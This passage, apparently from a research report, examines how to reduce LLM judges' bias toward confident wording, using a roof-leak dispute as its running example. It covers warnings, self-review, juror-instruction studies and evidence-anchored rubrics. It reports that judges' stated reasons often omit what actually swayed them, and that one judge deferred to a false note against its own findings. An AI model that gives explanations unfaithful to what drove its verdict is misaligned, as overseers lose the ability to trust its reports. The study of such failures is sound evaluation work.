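The instruction can be a general call for fairness, a warning that names the bias, or a request that the judge review its own verdict. For the leak dispute, they might read as follows:

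| Instruction | When the judge receives it | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| General call for fairness | Before the verdict | Be objective and avoid any bias. |
| Named warning | Before the verdict | Judges tend to favor parties who sound certain. Do not prefer a claim because a party states it firmly, or mark it down because a party hedges. |
| Self-review | After a first verdict | You found for the contractor. Consider whether either party's tone of certainty influenced you, then decide again. |

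The general instruction to avoid bias doesn't mention certainty, so the judge has to determine what counts as bias. A judge that treats a firm tone as evidence of a strong case may not identify any bias to correct.

General instructions to be fair appear to do little to reduce bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" only slightly reduced a GPT model's tendency to favor candidates aligned with itself. That is a different bias, but the peer-review experiments suggest something similar about tone, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred confident papers whether or not the prompt asked for fair feedback.

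A warning that names the bias gives the judge more information. Yin and colleagues wrote one that describes confidence bias as a tendency to favor answers that express high certainty or use phrases such as "beyond any doubt". In it, they tell the judge not to penalize phrases such as "I'm not sure" and to consider only the factual content.

Their self-review runs the judge model three times instead of once. The model first gives a verdict without explaining it. It then receives the question, both answers, the verdict and a description of the bias, reasons about whether the bias affected the verdict, and answers yes or no. Finally, it decides again with this analysis in its prompt.

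### Results when the false answer sounds certain

Yin and colleagues tried both methods on the 500 question pairs described earlier, in which the false answer sounds certain and the true one is meant to sound unsure. They also tried using RBD-8B, a separately trained bias detector, for the middle step of the review. The table shows how often each judge chose the true answer.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Named warning | Self-review | Separate detector |
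|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 91.6% |

The ordinary prompt already asks the judge to avoid bias and be as objective as possible, so the gains are in addition to any effect of that general instruction.

The warning cut gpt-oss-120b's errors from 38 to 20 and Gemma 4's from 36 to 18. Self-review did about as well. Claude Opus 4.6 made only five errors to begin with, so this test can hardly show whether either method helps it.

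The separate detector made the other two judges slightly worse, by five or six answers each. Its developers had trained it on four biases other than confidence: answer order, answer length, majority opinion and emotional tone. Yin and colleagues expect a version trained on confidence bias to do better. A prompt is easier to adapt than the detector, because anyone can extend it to a new bias by describing that bias.

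It is less clear how specific the description needs to be. In a further test on Claude Opus 4.6, Yin and colleagues replaced it with a general question about "any systematic bias". Accuracy on the confidence pairs was 99.2%, but there were so few errors to correct that this result is weak evidence. There was more room for improvement in their test of verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, yet the general review raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%. A review that named the bias reached 98.6%, and one that listed all seven biases in the study, without saying which applied, reached 97.8%. Yin and colleagues conclude that a general review is nearly as effective as a specific one, but the verbosity results suggest that naming the bias can matter a good deal.

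### Fabricated citations

In another test, the false answers cited invented research, such as a 2021 paper documenting phones that died when people charged them past 100%. The judges made many more errors on this test, and for at least one judge the two methods no longer gave similar results.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Named warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
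| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The warning helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 far more than self-review did, but the difference was negligible for gpt-oss-120b. Of the 106 questions that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong under the ordinary prompt, it answered 62 correctly with the warning and 28 with self-review.

Yin and colleagues looked at why the reviews failed. Typically, the reviewing model recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the false answer was relevant to the question. For example, when asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, the judge chose the answer that said the paper had documented a link with vaccination. The reviewing model noted that the paper was fraudulent, then concluded that the judge had probably chosen the answer for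 its relevance. Yin and colleagues argue that a warning avoids this problem because the judge discounts the citation before reaching a verdict, and doesn't have to work out afterward why it chose an answer.

The wording of the review prompt may also have contributed. It allowed a finding of bias only on clear, specific evidence and counted ambiguous cases as unbiased. A judge can nearly always find another possible reason for its verdict. If it had ruled for the contractor in the leak dispute, for example, it could point out that the contractor said what caused the leak, while the homeowner wrote only that the flashing was loose. It could give this reason even if the word "unquestionably" had determined its verdict.

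Copying the citation warning into a prompt for disputes would be a mistake. The warning tells the judge to ignore whether an argument includes references. Ignoring them did no harm in the experiment, because the citations were fabricated and always supported the false answer. But in the leak dispute, the reference to the inspector's photograph is the most useful part of the homeowner's submission.

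### The missing condition

The gains on the confidence pairs don't show that the warned judges became neutral, because a new preference for hedged text would also have raised their scores.

The warning's wording is a reason to take that possibility seriously. It includes the sentence "Overconfidence can mask falsehoods" and a reminder that a hedged answer may still be correct, but no reminder that a confident answer may be correct too. Only the final line, about ignoring how confident or uncertain the author sounds, applies equally to confident and hedged answers.

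The missing condition is the other half of the crossed test, in which the true answer is made assertive and the false one hedged. It would run each judge on the same 500 questions, with and without the warning. The table shows why this condition matters. The first column of figures gives real results for gpt-oss-120b, and the figures in the second are invented.

| Judge | False answer confident | True answer confident (invented) | Average |
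|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 92.4% | 98% | 95.2% |
| Warned, now neutral | 96.0% | 96% | 96.0% |
| Warned, now suspicious of confidence | 96.0% | 88% | 92.0% |

The two warned judges look identical in the experiment, but the suspicious one has become less accurate overall. In the leak dispute, that judge would penalize a contractor for writing "definitely" after watching the storm tear tiles off the roof.

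The experiment also lacks a run with both answers in plain language, so we can't tell how many of gpt-oss-120b's 38 errors were related to tone and how many it would have made anyway. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, so a warning could reduce errors by making the judge more skeptical of familiar claims, without changing how it responds to certainty.

The hedging was also inconsistent. In the example Yin and colleagues print, the supposedly hedged true answer states without any hedge that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death. They checked 50 rewritten pairs by hand and found that the answers read naturally and kept their factual content. But if many of the true answers had no hedge, the test partly measures how judges treat boosters, which seem to affect judges less than hedges do.

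A more balanced warning might read, "A claim may be true or false whether it is stated firmly or hedged." Testing whether this wording works better would still require the missing condition.

### Reasoning first, and a ban on tone in a legal task

The prompt can also tell the judge to reason before it gives a verdict. In Soumik's comparison of nine strategies, this reduced the preference for markdown formatting from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0% on pairs in which the worse answer had superficially attractive features, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed at 83.5%.

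None of this involved certainty, and none of the nine strategies told the judge to disregard anything, although Soumik recommends such an instruction for formatting as an alternative to giving all texts the same format. Formatting may be easier to ignore than wording, because a judge that reasons about the leak is likely to repeat the parties' own phrases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that telling a judge to ignore persuasive language helped only partly, and that having it reason first tended to worsen the effect of such language.

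The closest test on legal text is *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 1.5 Flash classified 300 clauses from online terms of service in each of four languages as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. With a basic prompt, the model often rated clauses as fairer than the human annotators had.

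The researchers then wrote a second prompt with the line "Do not let tone, phrasing, or politeness influence your decision." Accuracy rose considerably in all four languages. A third prompt kept this line and encouraged the model not to hesitate to give a strong classification if a clause created a significant imbalance, and accuracy rose slightly further. In English, it rose from about 44% under the first prompt to 66% under the third.

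The ban on tone may not have caused the improvement, because the second prompt also told the model to consider the legal effect of each clause and its impact on consumers, and to be objective and impartial. To isolate the effect of the ban, a tester would have to add that one line to the basic prompt and change nothing else.

The third prompt sometimes made the model overcorrect, changing correct labels of "potentially unfair" to "clearly unfair". The most likely cause is the prompt's encouragement to choose strong labels, so this is not evidence that instructing a model to disregard tone causes overcorrection. It does show that a prompt written to correct a bias in one direction can introduce errors in the other, even when overall accuracy improves.

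The task also differs from judging a dispute, because a contract clause has no opponent and its politeness or formality is not the same as a party's certainty about a disputed fact.

### Jurors told to disregard evidence

Courts have used similar instructions for much longer. In American trials, a human judge who rules testimony inadmissible after the jury has heard it can tell jurors to ignore it. Sklansky (2013) calls this an "instruction to disregard". *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and that instructions to ignore it did not effectively eliminate this influence.

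Telling jurors to disregard information sometimes increases its influence. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes research from the 1950s in which mock jurors learned that a defendant was insured. Those whom the judge told to disregard this awarded more money than those who heard it without objection. Jurors also sometimes overcorrect, according to *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, trying so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they lean toward the defendant.

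Psychologists offer two main explanations for the failures. One is that trying to suppress a thought makes people more sensitive to it, especially when they have a lot else to remember. The other, called reactance, is that people resist restrictions on their freedom to decide. Both theories are about people, and there is no particular reason to expect reactance in a language model. Mentioning tone in a warning could still make it more prominent, which is one more reason to test whether the warning hurts as well as whether it helps.

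The reason jurors hear for disregarding evidence may also matter. Sandberg and colleagues describe a study in which mock jurors were less likely to convict when told that a wiretap was unreliable than when told that the police had obtained it illegally. A prompt for the leak could likewise explain why tone is a poor guide, for example because people who are equally sure of something express it differently.

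Sandberg and colleagues tested a package of four measures. The defense lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for mentioning an old conviction, the judge gave a substantive reason for excluding it, jurors committed in advance to disregarding inadmissible evidence, and they offered advice to future jurors. In an experiment with 624 people, the odds of a guilty verdict were about 1.5 times as high with a plain instruction as with the full package. The result was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.049).

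A plain instruction made no significant difference in that experiment, but the inadmissible evidence had no significant effect either. This left little bias for the instruction to remove, so the experiment is weak evidence that the instruction fails.

#### Skepticism without better judgment

A closer parallel to confidence bias comes from eyewitness cases, where courts warn jurors about testimony that they may still use. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* says that expert testimony on eyewitnesses can increase jurors' skepticism, so that they disbelieve all eyewitnesses, or their sensitivity, so that they better distinguish good identifications from bad ones. Expert testimony increased skepticism in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995, but it improved sensitivity in only two of the eight studies that allowed a check on it.

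*The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested a detailed jury instruction that New Jersey introduced in 2012. The instruction explains how memory works, lists factors that affect identifications, and cautions that a witness's confidence alone may not indicate reliability. In the study, 335 people watched a video of a murder trial that depended on one witness. In the strong version, the officer who ran the photographic lineup did not know which person was the suspect. In the weak version, the officer knew, asked leading questions and confirmed the witness's choice afterward. The table shows the percentage of mock jurors who voted to convict.

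| Instruction | Weak identification | Strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 26% |
| New Jersey | 9% | 12% |

The new instruction cut convictions by 14 percentage points in both versions. Jurors became more skeptical but no better at recognizing a reliable identification. If Papailiou and colleagues had tested only the weak version, they could have mistaken the drop in convictions for better judgment. The experiment by Yin and colleagues is limited in the same way as such a test would have been.

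The New Jersey instruction covers much more than confidence, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that one caution. But an older, shorter instruction also reduced sensitivity to the strength of the identification in one test. Papailiou and colleagues report that it cut convictions from 41% to 7% when the identification was strong and left them at 3% when it was weak.

More thorough instruction has worked better. In a study that Papailiou and colleagues describe, mock jurors who viewed 24 slides on what makes an identification reliable convicted in 55% of strong cases and 16% of weak ones, while jurors given standard instructions convicted in about 30% of both. For the leak, the equivalent instruction would explain when a party's certainty is well founded, such as when the homeowner saw the water come in, instead of only warning that certainty can mislead. Nobody appears to have tested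 this on a language-model judge deciding a dispute.

A juror who hears about an earlier conviction has to ignore a fact that may seem relevant to guilt, whereas the language model judging the leak dispute only has to ignore how the parties express themselves, which may be easier. The juror studies therefore show which errors to look for in models, but not how common they will be.

### The doubts that a compliant judge ignores

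Telling the judge to disregard tone leaves the file unchanged, so a human arbitrator reviewing the case can still see the homeowner's "I think." The judge also still gets the sources, limits and concessions that a rewriter might have lost.

But information can be in the file without affecting the verdict. Suppose the homeowner writes, "I think the flashing was loose, but nobody has been up there since the storm." A judge that follows the instruction literally gives this claim as much weight as if the homeowner had inspected the roof that morning, so the same information is lost as if someone had deleted "I think". As in the earlier example of an honest homeowner and a strategic contractor, such a judge is less accurate than one that has information about whose markers are reliable.

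The judge may also apply the instruction too broadly. "At least near the chimney" limits the claim and "perhaps the storm made it worse" makes a concession, but both could look like the uncertain language that the judge is supposed to ignore. A narrower instruction might be safer:

"Do not favor a party because it sounds more certain. Consider the sources each party names, the limits it places on its claims, anything it concedes, and any reason it gives for being unsure."

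With this wording, the judge would still consider the homeowner's explanation that nobody has inspected the flashing, because that is a reason for doubt and not just tone. It would still disregard an unexplained "I think". The judge would also have to make finer distinctions, and we don't yet know whether current models can do so reliably.

The results from Yin and colleagues can't show how much information a judge loses when it is warned to disregard tone. In their pairs, the true answer was meant to be the hedged one, whereas in the eyewitness research hedges were more common in incorrect statements. To measure the loss, a tester would need cases where the parties' doubts are genuine and somewhat informative, and would compare the judge's accuracy on them with and without the warning.

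### Checking whether the judge complied

A single verdict doesn't show whether the judge followed the instruction. If the homeowner wins, the judge may have ignored tone and relied on the photograph, or it may have penalized the contractor for writing "unquestionably". Likewise, the contractor may win because the weather record was convincing or because the judge counted the homeowner's hedges against the claim despite the instruction.

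Asking the judge for reasons doesn't solve the problem. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose one answer from each pair and justify the choice. They attached irrelevant labels to the answers, such as the author's education or the date of the text, then swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged.

Swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 on answers to factual questions shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. The dates did not appear in either model's stated reasons. A judge in the leak dispute could similarly write a page about the photograph and the weather record without mentioning the word that changed its verdict.

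A model can mention an influence and still be swayed by it. On the factual questions, Gemma 3 referred to the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%, yet their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. This is a reason not to accept a statement such as "I have disregarded the parties' tone" as proof of compliance, although date labels are not markers of certainty and the models are older than most current judges.

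A tester can learn more by running the marker swap described earlier with the warning in place. If the judge sides with whichever party hedges, homeowner or contractor, the warning may have replaced a penalty for hedging with a preference for it.

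## Rubrics that tie scores to evidence

A rubric that ties scores to evidence requires the judge to record the passage or exhibit behind each score, so a reviewer can check it. If the judge cites a photograph as showing a gap, for example, an arbitrator can look for the gap in the photograph. Telling the judge to disregard expressions of certainty gives a reviewer almost nothing to check.

### Criteria with and without citations

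Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. Nothing in that definition obliges the judge to show what a score rests on. An evidence-anchored rubric adds a rule about what can justify a score:

| Rubric | Instruction to the judge | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria only | Score each party from 0 to 5 for accuracy and clarity. | Contractor 4 and 5, homeowner 3 and 4 |
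| Evidence-anchored | Score each claim from 0 to 2. For any score above 0, name the exhibit and the part of it that supports the claim. | "The flashing was loose": 2 (inspector's email, second sentence) |

The judge can satisfy the criteria-only rubric without opening an exhibit. With nothing to check the contractor's sentence against, it may treat the word "unquestionably" as a sign of accuracy. It may then give the sentence another point for clarity, because a sentence without hedges is shorter and more direct. Naming a criterion "evidence" does not prevent this. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested AI reviewers, confident wording raised the "evidence" scores too.

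A good impression on one criterion can also raise the scores on others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 language models that graded essays, using the correlation between criteria that remained after accounting for the essays' overall quality. The correlation averaged 0.26, about the same as in the more halo-prone of two groups of human graders, although such figures depend heavily on the method of calculation. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model's judgment on one criterion depends on which other criteria it considers at the same time.

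The judge can consider one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main experiments. This could stop a high mark for clarity from raising the mark for accuracy, but it would not help if a word like "unquestionably" raised the accuracy mark directly.

### Proof-Before-Preference

Proof-Before-Preference, a procedure from *Faithful or Fabricated?*, makes the judge collect evidence before it states a preference. Its designers built it for comparing two summaries of a document on four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It has four steps:

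1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each criterion and quotes or identifies the passage that supports the note. It gives no scores and no verdict.
2. The procedure locks the notes, so the judge can't edit them later.
3. The judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the locked notes.
4. The procedure adds up the scores, normally with equal weights, and ranks the summaries. The judge's one-sentence justification must refer to the notes.

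The total for a summary s is therefore

total(s) = Σ w_c × score_c(locked notes on s)

where c is a criterion and w_c is its weight.

Describing the evidence first is meant to prevent rationalization. A judge that picks the contractor first can easily find reasons afterward, and might call a firm tone "precision". If it has to describe the photograph before comparing the parties, it has less opportunity to fit the description to a verdict.

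#### The confidence test

The researchers tested the procedure on pairs of summaries that a single language model had written as paraphrases of each other. They rewrote one summary in each pair to sound more assertive without changing its facts. The judges were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, all small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

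The main measure is the increase in how often the judge chooses the assertive text:

shift = max(0, P(chosen when assertive) − P(chosen before the rewrite))

If a judge chose a summary in 50 of 100 comparisons before the rewrite and in 57 afterward, the shift would be 0.07. The table gives the range of shifts across the five judges. The last column shows how often the judges' explanations used language that matched the assertive cue.

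| Procedure | Shift toward the assertive text | Explanations matching the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.04 to 0.11 | 48% to 67% |
| Criteria alone | 0.08 to 0.14 | 50% to 70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0.00 to 0.02 | 18% to 26% |

Listing the criteria seems to have made the bias worse. The researchers suggest that an assertive tone raised scores on criteria such as fluency. The three methods ranked in the same order when one summary was padded with redundant words instead, with shifts of 0.04 to 0.11 for direct verdicts, 0.09 to 0.14 for criteria alone, and 0.00 to 0.02 for locked evidence.

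The study reports no confidence intervals and includes no repeat runs with different random seeds. The ranges for direct verdicts and criteria alone overlap, so the apparent harm from listing criteria could be partly due to chance. The advantage of locked evidence is more convincing because it is large compared with the other differences, but it was still measured on small models judging summaries.

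The result is also harder to interpret because the judges declared so many ties. Before any rewrite, they tied 82% to 94% of pairs under Proof-Before-Preference, compared with 71% to 84% under criteria alone and none under direct verdicts. Most of these ties were reasonable, as two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Ties cannot explain the whole improvement, because judges with criteria alone also tied most pairs and still moved toward the assertive text.

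But a judge can't declare a tie between the contractor and the homeowner, because somebody has to pay for the roof. If it had to choose, it might decide close cases by tone, as GPT-4o-mini did when Datta and Baitalik gave it two correct answers.

The measure is also limited because it counts only movement toward the assertive text. A judge that had turned against assertive writing would score zero, and so would one that called every pair a tie. The paired summaries were about equally good, so the test can't show whether a judge with locked notes still recognizes the better text when there is one. A test that varied quality and assertiveness independently would address both limitations.

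### Locked notes and stronger models

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested locking on two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The models judged 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had stated a preference. In one version, the judge listed criteria and exact evidence, then chose a winner with both answers still in view. In another, one run of the model wrote down the evidence and a second run chose a winner from those notes, without seeing the question or the answers.

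| Procedure | Agreement with people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement with people, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Evidence first, answers in view | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Locked notes only | 71.7% | 70.0% |

Asking the judges for evidence did no harm, but taking the answers away did, and it also made the judges less consistent. Under direct verdicts, swapping the order of the answers changed 10.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts and 8.3% of GPT-5's. With locked notes, it changed 18.9% and 15.9%. Singh attributes this to notes leaving out distinctions that a judge can't recover without returning to the original texts. In a secondary analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the criterion that mattered most to people appeared in 73.4% of its explanations under direct verdicts and 65.2% with locked notes.

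Singh did not test confidence bias. People's preferences may reward confident writing, so part of the fall in agreement could reflect less bias, although that would not explain the greater sensitivity to order. Singh's lock made it impossible for the judge to look back. The printed prompt for Proof-Before-Preference includes the document and both summaries and tells the judge to score from the notes alone, so its lock seems to depend partly on the judge following that instruction.

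Singh also points out that a reasoning model may not reach its decision in the order its output suggests. It may settle on the contractor before writing its first note, and then choose notes that fit.

A possible compromise for the leak is to let the judge score from its locked notes and the exhibits, but not the submissions. The judge could then look at the photograph again without rereading "unquestionably". No published test appears to cover this arrangement.

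### RULERS

A judge can invent a quotation or take it from the wrong place. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a three-stage system in which a program checks each quotation.

In the first stage, a language model turns a written rubric into a fixed checklist, with 20 items for each task tested. The system stores the checklist with a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Every essay or summary in a task is therefore checked against the same questions.

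In the second stage, the system numbers the sentences of the text. The judge marks each checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and quotes numbered sentences to support its marks. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the sentence the judge cited. The system then adds the marks for each trait, such as organization, and divides by the highest possible total. Five items with marks of 2, 2, 1, 0 and 1 would give 6 out of 10, which the system converts to the rubric's scale.

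In the third stage, calibration, the system uses 200 human-scored texts to learn how the judge's marks correspond to human ones, and corrects for a judge that is generally too strict or too lenient.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

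| Task | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS without quotations | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Text written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

RULERS agreed best with human scores in 14 of the 16 combinations of four judges and four tasks. The exceptions were the two Llama judges on summaries. Calibration alone doesn't explain the advantage, because the same correction improved direct scores less.

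The quotations contributed the least of the three stages. Removing them lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, which is close to the margin of error. Their main benefit may be letting a person check the scores afterward.

This was not a test of confidence bias, since nobody changed how certain a text sounded and compared the scores. High agreement with human graders can also hide the bias. If the graders reward assertive essays, a system calibrated to their scores will too. That may be fair for essays, where confident writing is arguably part of the skill, but not for a dispute about a roof. To calibrate a system, a tribunal would also need many past disputes with trustworthy scores.

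### Quoting a submission and citing an exhibit

The quotation check in RULERS confirms that the quoted words appear in the text. This suits essay grading, because the judge is grading the text itself. In a dispute, a quotation from a party's own submission proves only that the party made the claim. If a party wrote "The storm unquestionably caused the leak," that quotation would pass the check whether or not the storm caused the leak.

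Suppose the weather record shows heavy rain and strong gusts on the night of the leak, the inspector reports loose flashing beside the chimney in an email, and the photograph is blurred but consistent with the email. The table shows scores from 0 to 2 for three claims, based first on quotations and then on exhibits.

| Claim | Score from the submissions | Score from the exhibits |
|---|---|---|
| The storm caused the leak. | 2: "The storm unquestionably caused the leak." | 1: The weather record shows that a storm occurred, but not where the water got in. |
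| The flashing was loose. | 1: "I think the flashing was loose." | 2: The email reports it, and the photograph is consistent with the email. |
| The loose flashing let the water in. | 0: The homeowner never states this. | 0: No exhibit shows the water's route. |

Every quotation in the middle column is genuine, but the contractor still benefits from a booster. Locking the notes would preserve this bias. This could happen with the Proof-Before-Preference prompt, which allows quotations from the summaries as well as from the source document.

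The exhibits reverse the scores for the first two claims and show the missing step in the homeowner's case. An arbitrator who saw the zero could ask the inspector whether the gap was large enough to let in that much water. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, though, because the homeowner could gain points by dividing one claim into several.

The judge can still quote submissions, but a sensible rule is that a party's own words can narrow or concede its claim but can't prove it. If the contractor writes "The flashing was perhaps not perfect," the judge can cite those words against the contractor. It can also cite "at least near the chimney" to limit what the homeowner claims.

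Exhibits are not always independent evidence. If the contractor wrote "storm damage" on an invoice, the invoice only repeats the contractor's assertion. The inspector's email is also an assertion, but the inspector looked at the roof and probably has no stake in the outcome. The judge should therefore record who produced each exhibit, when, and how that person knew.

An exhibit can also be genuine but irrelevant. *FindLink* (2026) uses a judging prompt for science questions that includes the warning "a valid identifier alone does not prove support". The prompt normally limits an answer to 2 points out of 5 if a central claim lacks support. Under such a rule, citing the weather record would not count as support for a claim that the flashing was sound.

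#### Judges that can see the source

The judge has to see the exhibits to apply any of these rules. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three models decide whether 1,100 claims had support, with and without the source documents. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Guessing scores 0.5.

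In a separate test on answers from AI assistants, Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite them for every error it reported. False complaints fell modestly, from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, while the share of real errors found fell by only half a percentage point. But when the researchers gave the judge a source that belonged to a different item, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer, which suggests that giving a judge the wrong exhibit may be worse than giving it none.

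#### Correct citations and wrong verdicts

None of those tests involved tone. *Grounded but Not Immune* comes closer, because its judges could check the facts themselves but also received a false note from a supposed expert. One of its countermeasures, a checklist much like an evidence-anchored rubric, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 identify the task's requirements, cite something it had observed for each, and pass the work only if it had evidence for all of them.

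The checklist hardly helped against the false note, which overturned 18% of the judge's correct verdicts without the checklist and 16% with it. The checklist also made correct notes less effective. They corrected 30% of the judge's wrong verdicts without the checklist and 19% with it.

A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews did much better, cutting harmful reversals to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones to 12%. The warning was written with exact knowledge of the kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against an unexpected influence.

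In another experiment with the same judge, the note's influence grew steadily as its wording strengthened from "might" to "appears", "likely" and then "definitely". A contractor lacks the authority claimed in the note, but the result still shows that expressed certainty can influence a judge that can check the facts.

In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. A judge of the leak could also describe the photograph correctly, cite the email and still find for the contractor. Calculating the result from the scores, as Proof-Before-Preference does, would prevent the judge from overriding them at the last step. The judge could still adjust the scores, but a reviewer could check each one against its exhibit.

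### Truthful claims without documents

Suppose the homeowner went up to the attic during the storm and saw water running in beside the chimney, but took no photograph. The homeowner's account may be the best evidence in the case. A careful rewrite or a well-worded disregard instruction would keep it, but a strict evidence-anchored rubric gives it zero because there is nothing to cite.

A less severe rubric would distinguish a claim that no exhibit supports from one that an exhibit contradicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) uses a fact-checking prompt with four labels for each part of a claim: supports, refutes, insufficient and mixed. RULERS has a similar category for criteria that a short quotation can't fully justify, in which case the judge keeps its mark but lowers its confidence or refers the case to a person.

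In the homeowner's case, a rating of "insufficient" could lead the arbitrator to request a signed statement or ask what the water looked like. The judge would then have to weigh the homeowner's word, and tone could influence the judgment again. A rubric that excludes every unsupported assertion can't also credit truthful testimony.

#### Reasoning across several exhibits

The judge can infer some facts only by combining exhibits. A time-stamped photograph might show a wet ceiling at 6:40 p.m., while the weather record shows that the wind did not rise until 9 p.m. Together they suggest that the leak began before the wind could have caused it. A rubric that scores one passage at a time could miss this inference and give the homeowner no credit for it.

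Some evidence suggests that dividing a judgment into small parts causes such problems. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which, on tasks where completeness mattered, judges with one detailed overall rubric did better than judges that checked tiny criteria separately. Dividing the judgment so finely made it harder to notice what was missing from the whole.

One remedy is to allow a score to be based on several citations and an explicit inference, such as "The ceiling was wet more than two hours before the wind rose." A program can confirm both times, but a person or another model has to check whether the conclusion follows, because, for example, rain might have got in without wind.

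#### Parties with poor records

A contractor may keep invoices, dated photographs and emails as part of the job, while a homeowner may have only a few text messages. A rubric that applies the same rule to both can still favor the contractor, who can satisfy it more easily.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 60% of claims are true and nobody can document a false one. A party with good records can document 90% of its true claims, and a party with poor records only 40%. Without a document, either party gives a specific and consistent account for 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

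| Judge | Correct verdicts, good records | Correct verdicts, poor records |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only documented claims | 94% | 64% |
| Also weighs the party's account | 94% | 77% |

If only documents count, every error is a true claim that the judge rejects. Out of 100 claims, the party with good records loses 6 that it should have won, and the party with poor records loses 36. Weighing the account helps only the party with poor records, but the judge then also accepts 12 false claims out of 100 from that party.

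A missing document is also stronger evidence against the claim of a party that nearly always keeps records. Without a document, that party's claim is only 13% likely to be true, compared with 47% for the party with poor records. A rubric that gives both claims zero ignores this difference.

These results depend on specific accounts being more common when claims are true. If parties learned that the judge rewarded detail, those with false claims could invent it, and weighing testimony would help less.

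### The burden-of-proof reply

A defender of a strict rubric could reply that the law already accepts this drawback. In a civil case, the party bringing a claim usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. An honest homeowner who can't do so loses, and a rubric that requires evidence only makes that rule explicit.

The reply is partly persuasive. People who agree to documents-only arbitration know they will need written evidence, and some contracts also require written notice of a defect. A strict rubric also gives both sides a reason to keep better records.

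But the burden of proof matters only if the judge is still unpersuaded after weighing the evidence, and it does not normally make testimony worthless. In the example, a party with poor records and no document has a 47% chance of being right, so it loses under the ordinary standard. If it also gives a specific and consistent account, the chance rises to 68%, which meets the standard, but the strict rubric still rejects its claim. The burden of proof therefore justifies only part of the loss.

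The burden of proof on each issue also usually falls on one party, whereas a rubric that compares scores makes both parties prove something. If the homeowner is suing, the contractor may win without proving that the storm caused the leak, as long as the homeowner hasn't proved that the flashing did. In the table of exhibits, the homeowner has good evidence of loose flashing but none of the water's route. A judge that compared the parties' best scores would find for the homeowner, while one that applied the burden of proof might ask for more evidence or find for the contractor.

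An evidence-anchored rubric for disputes should therefore specify who has to prove each claim and what happens when the evidence is insufficient. That would also settle the ties that Proof-Before-Preference often produces, but in favor of the side that doesn't have the burden of proof. If the homeowner has to prove the cause, for example, the contractor wins every tie on that question.

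## Asking the parties for probabilities and holding them to account

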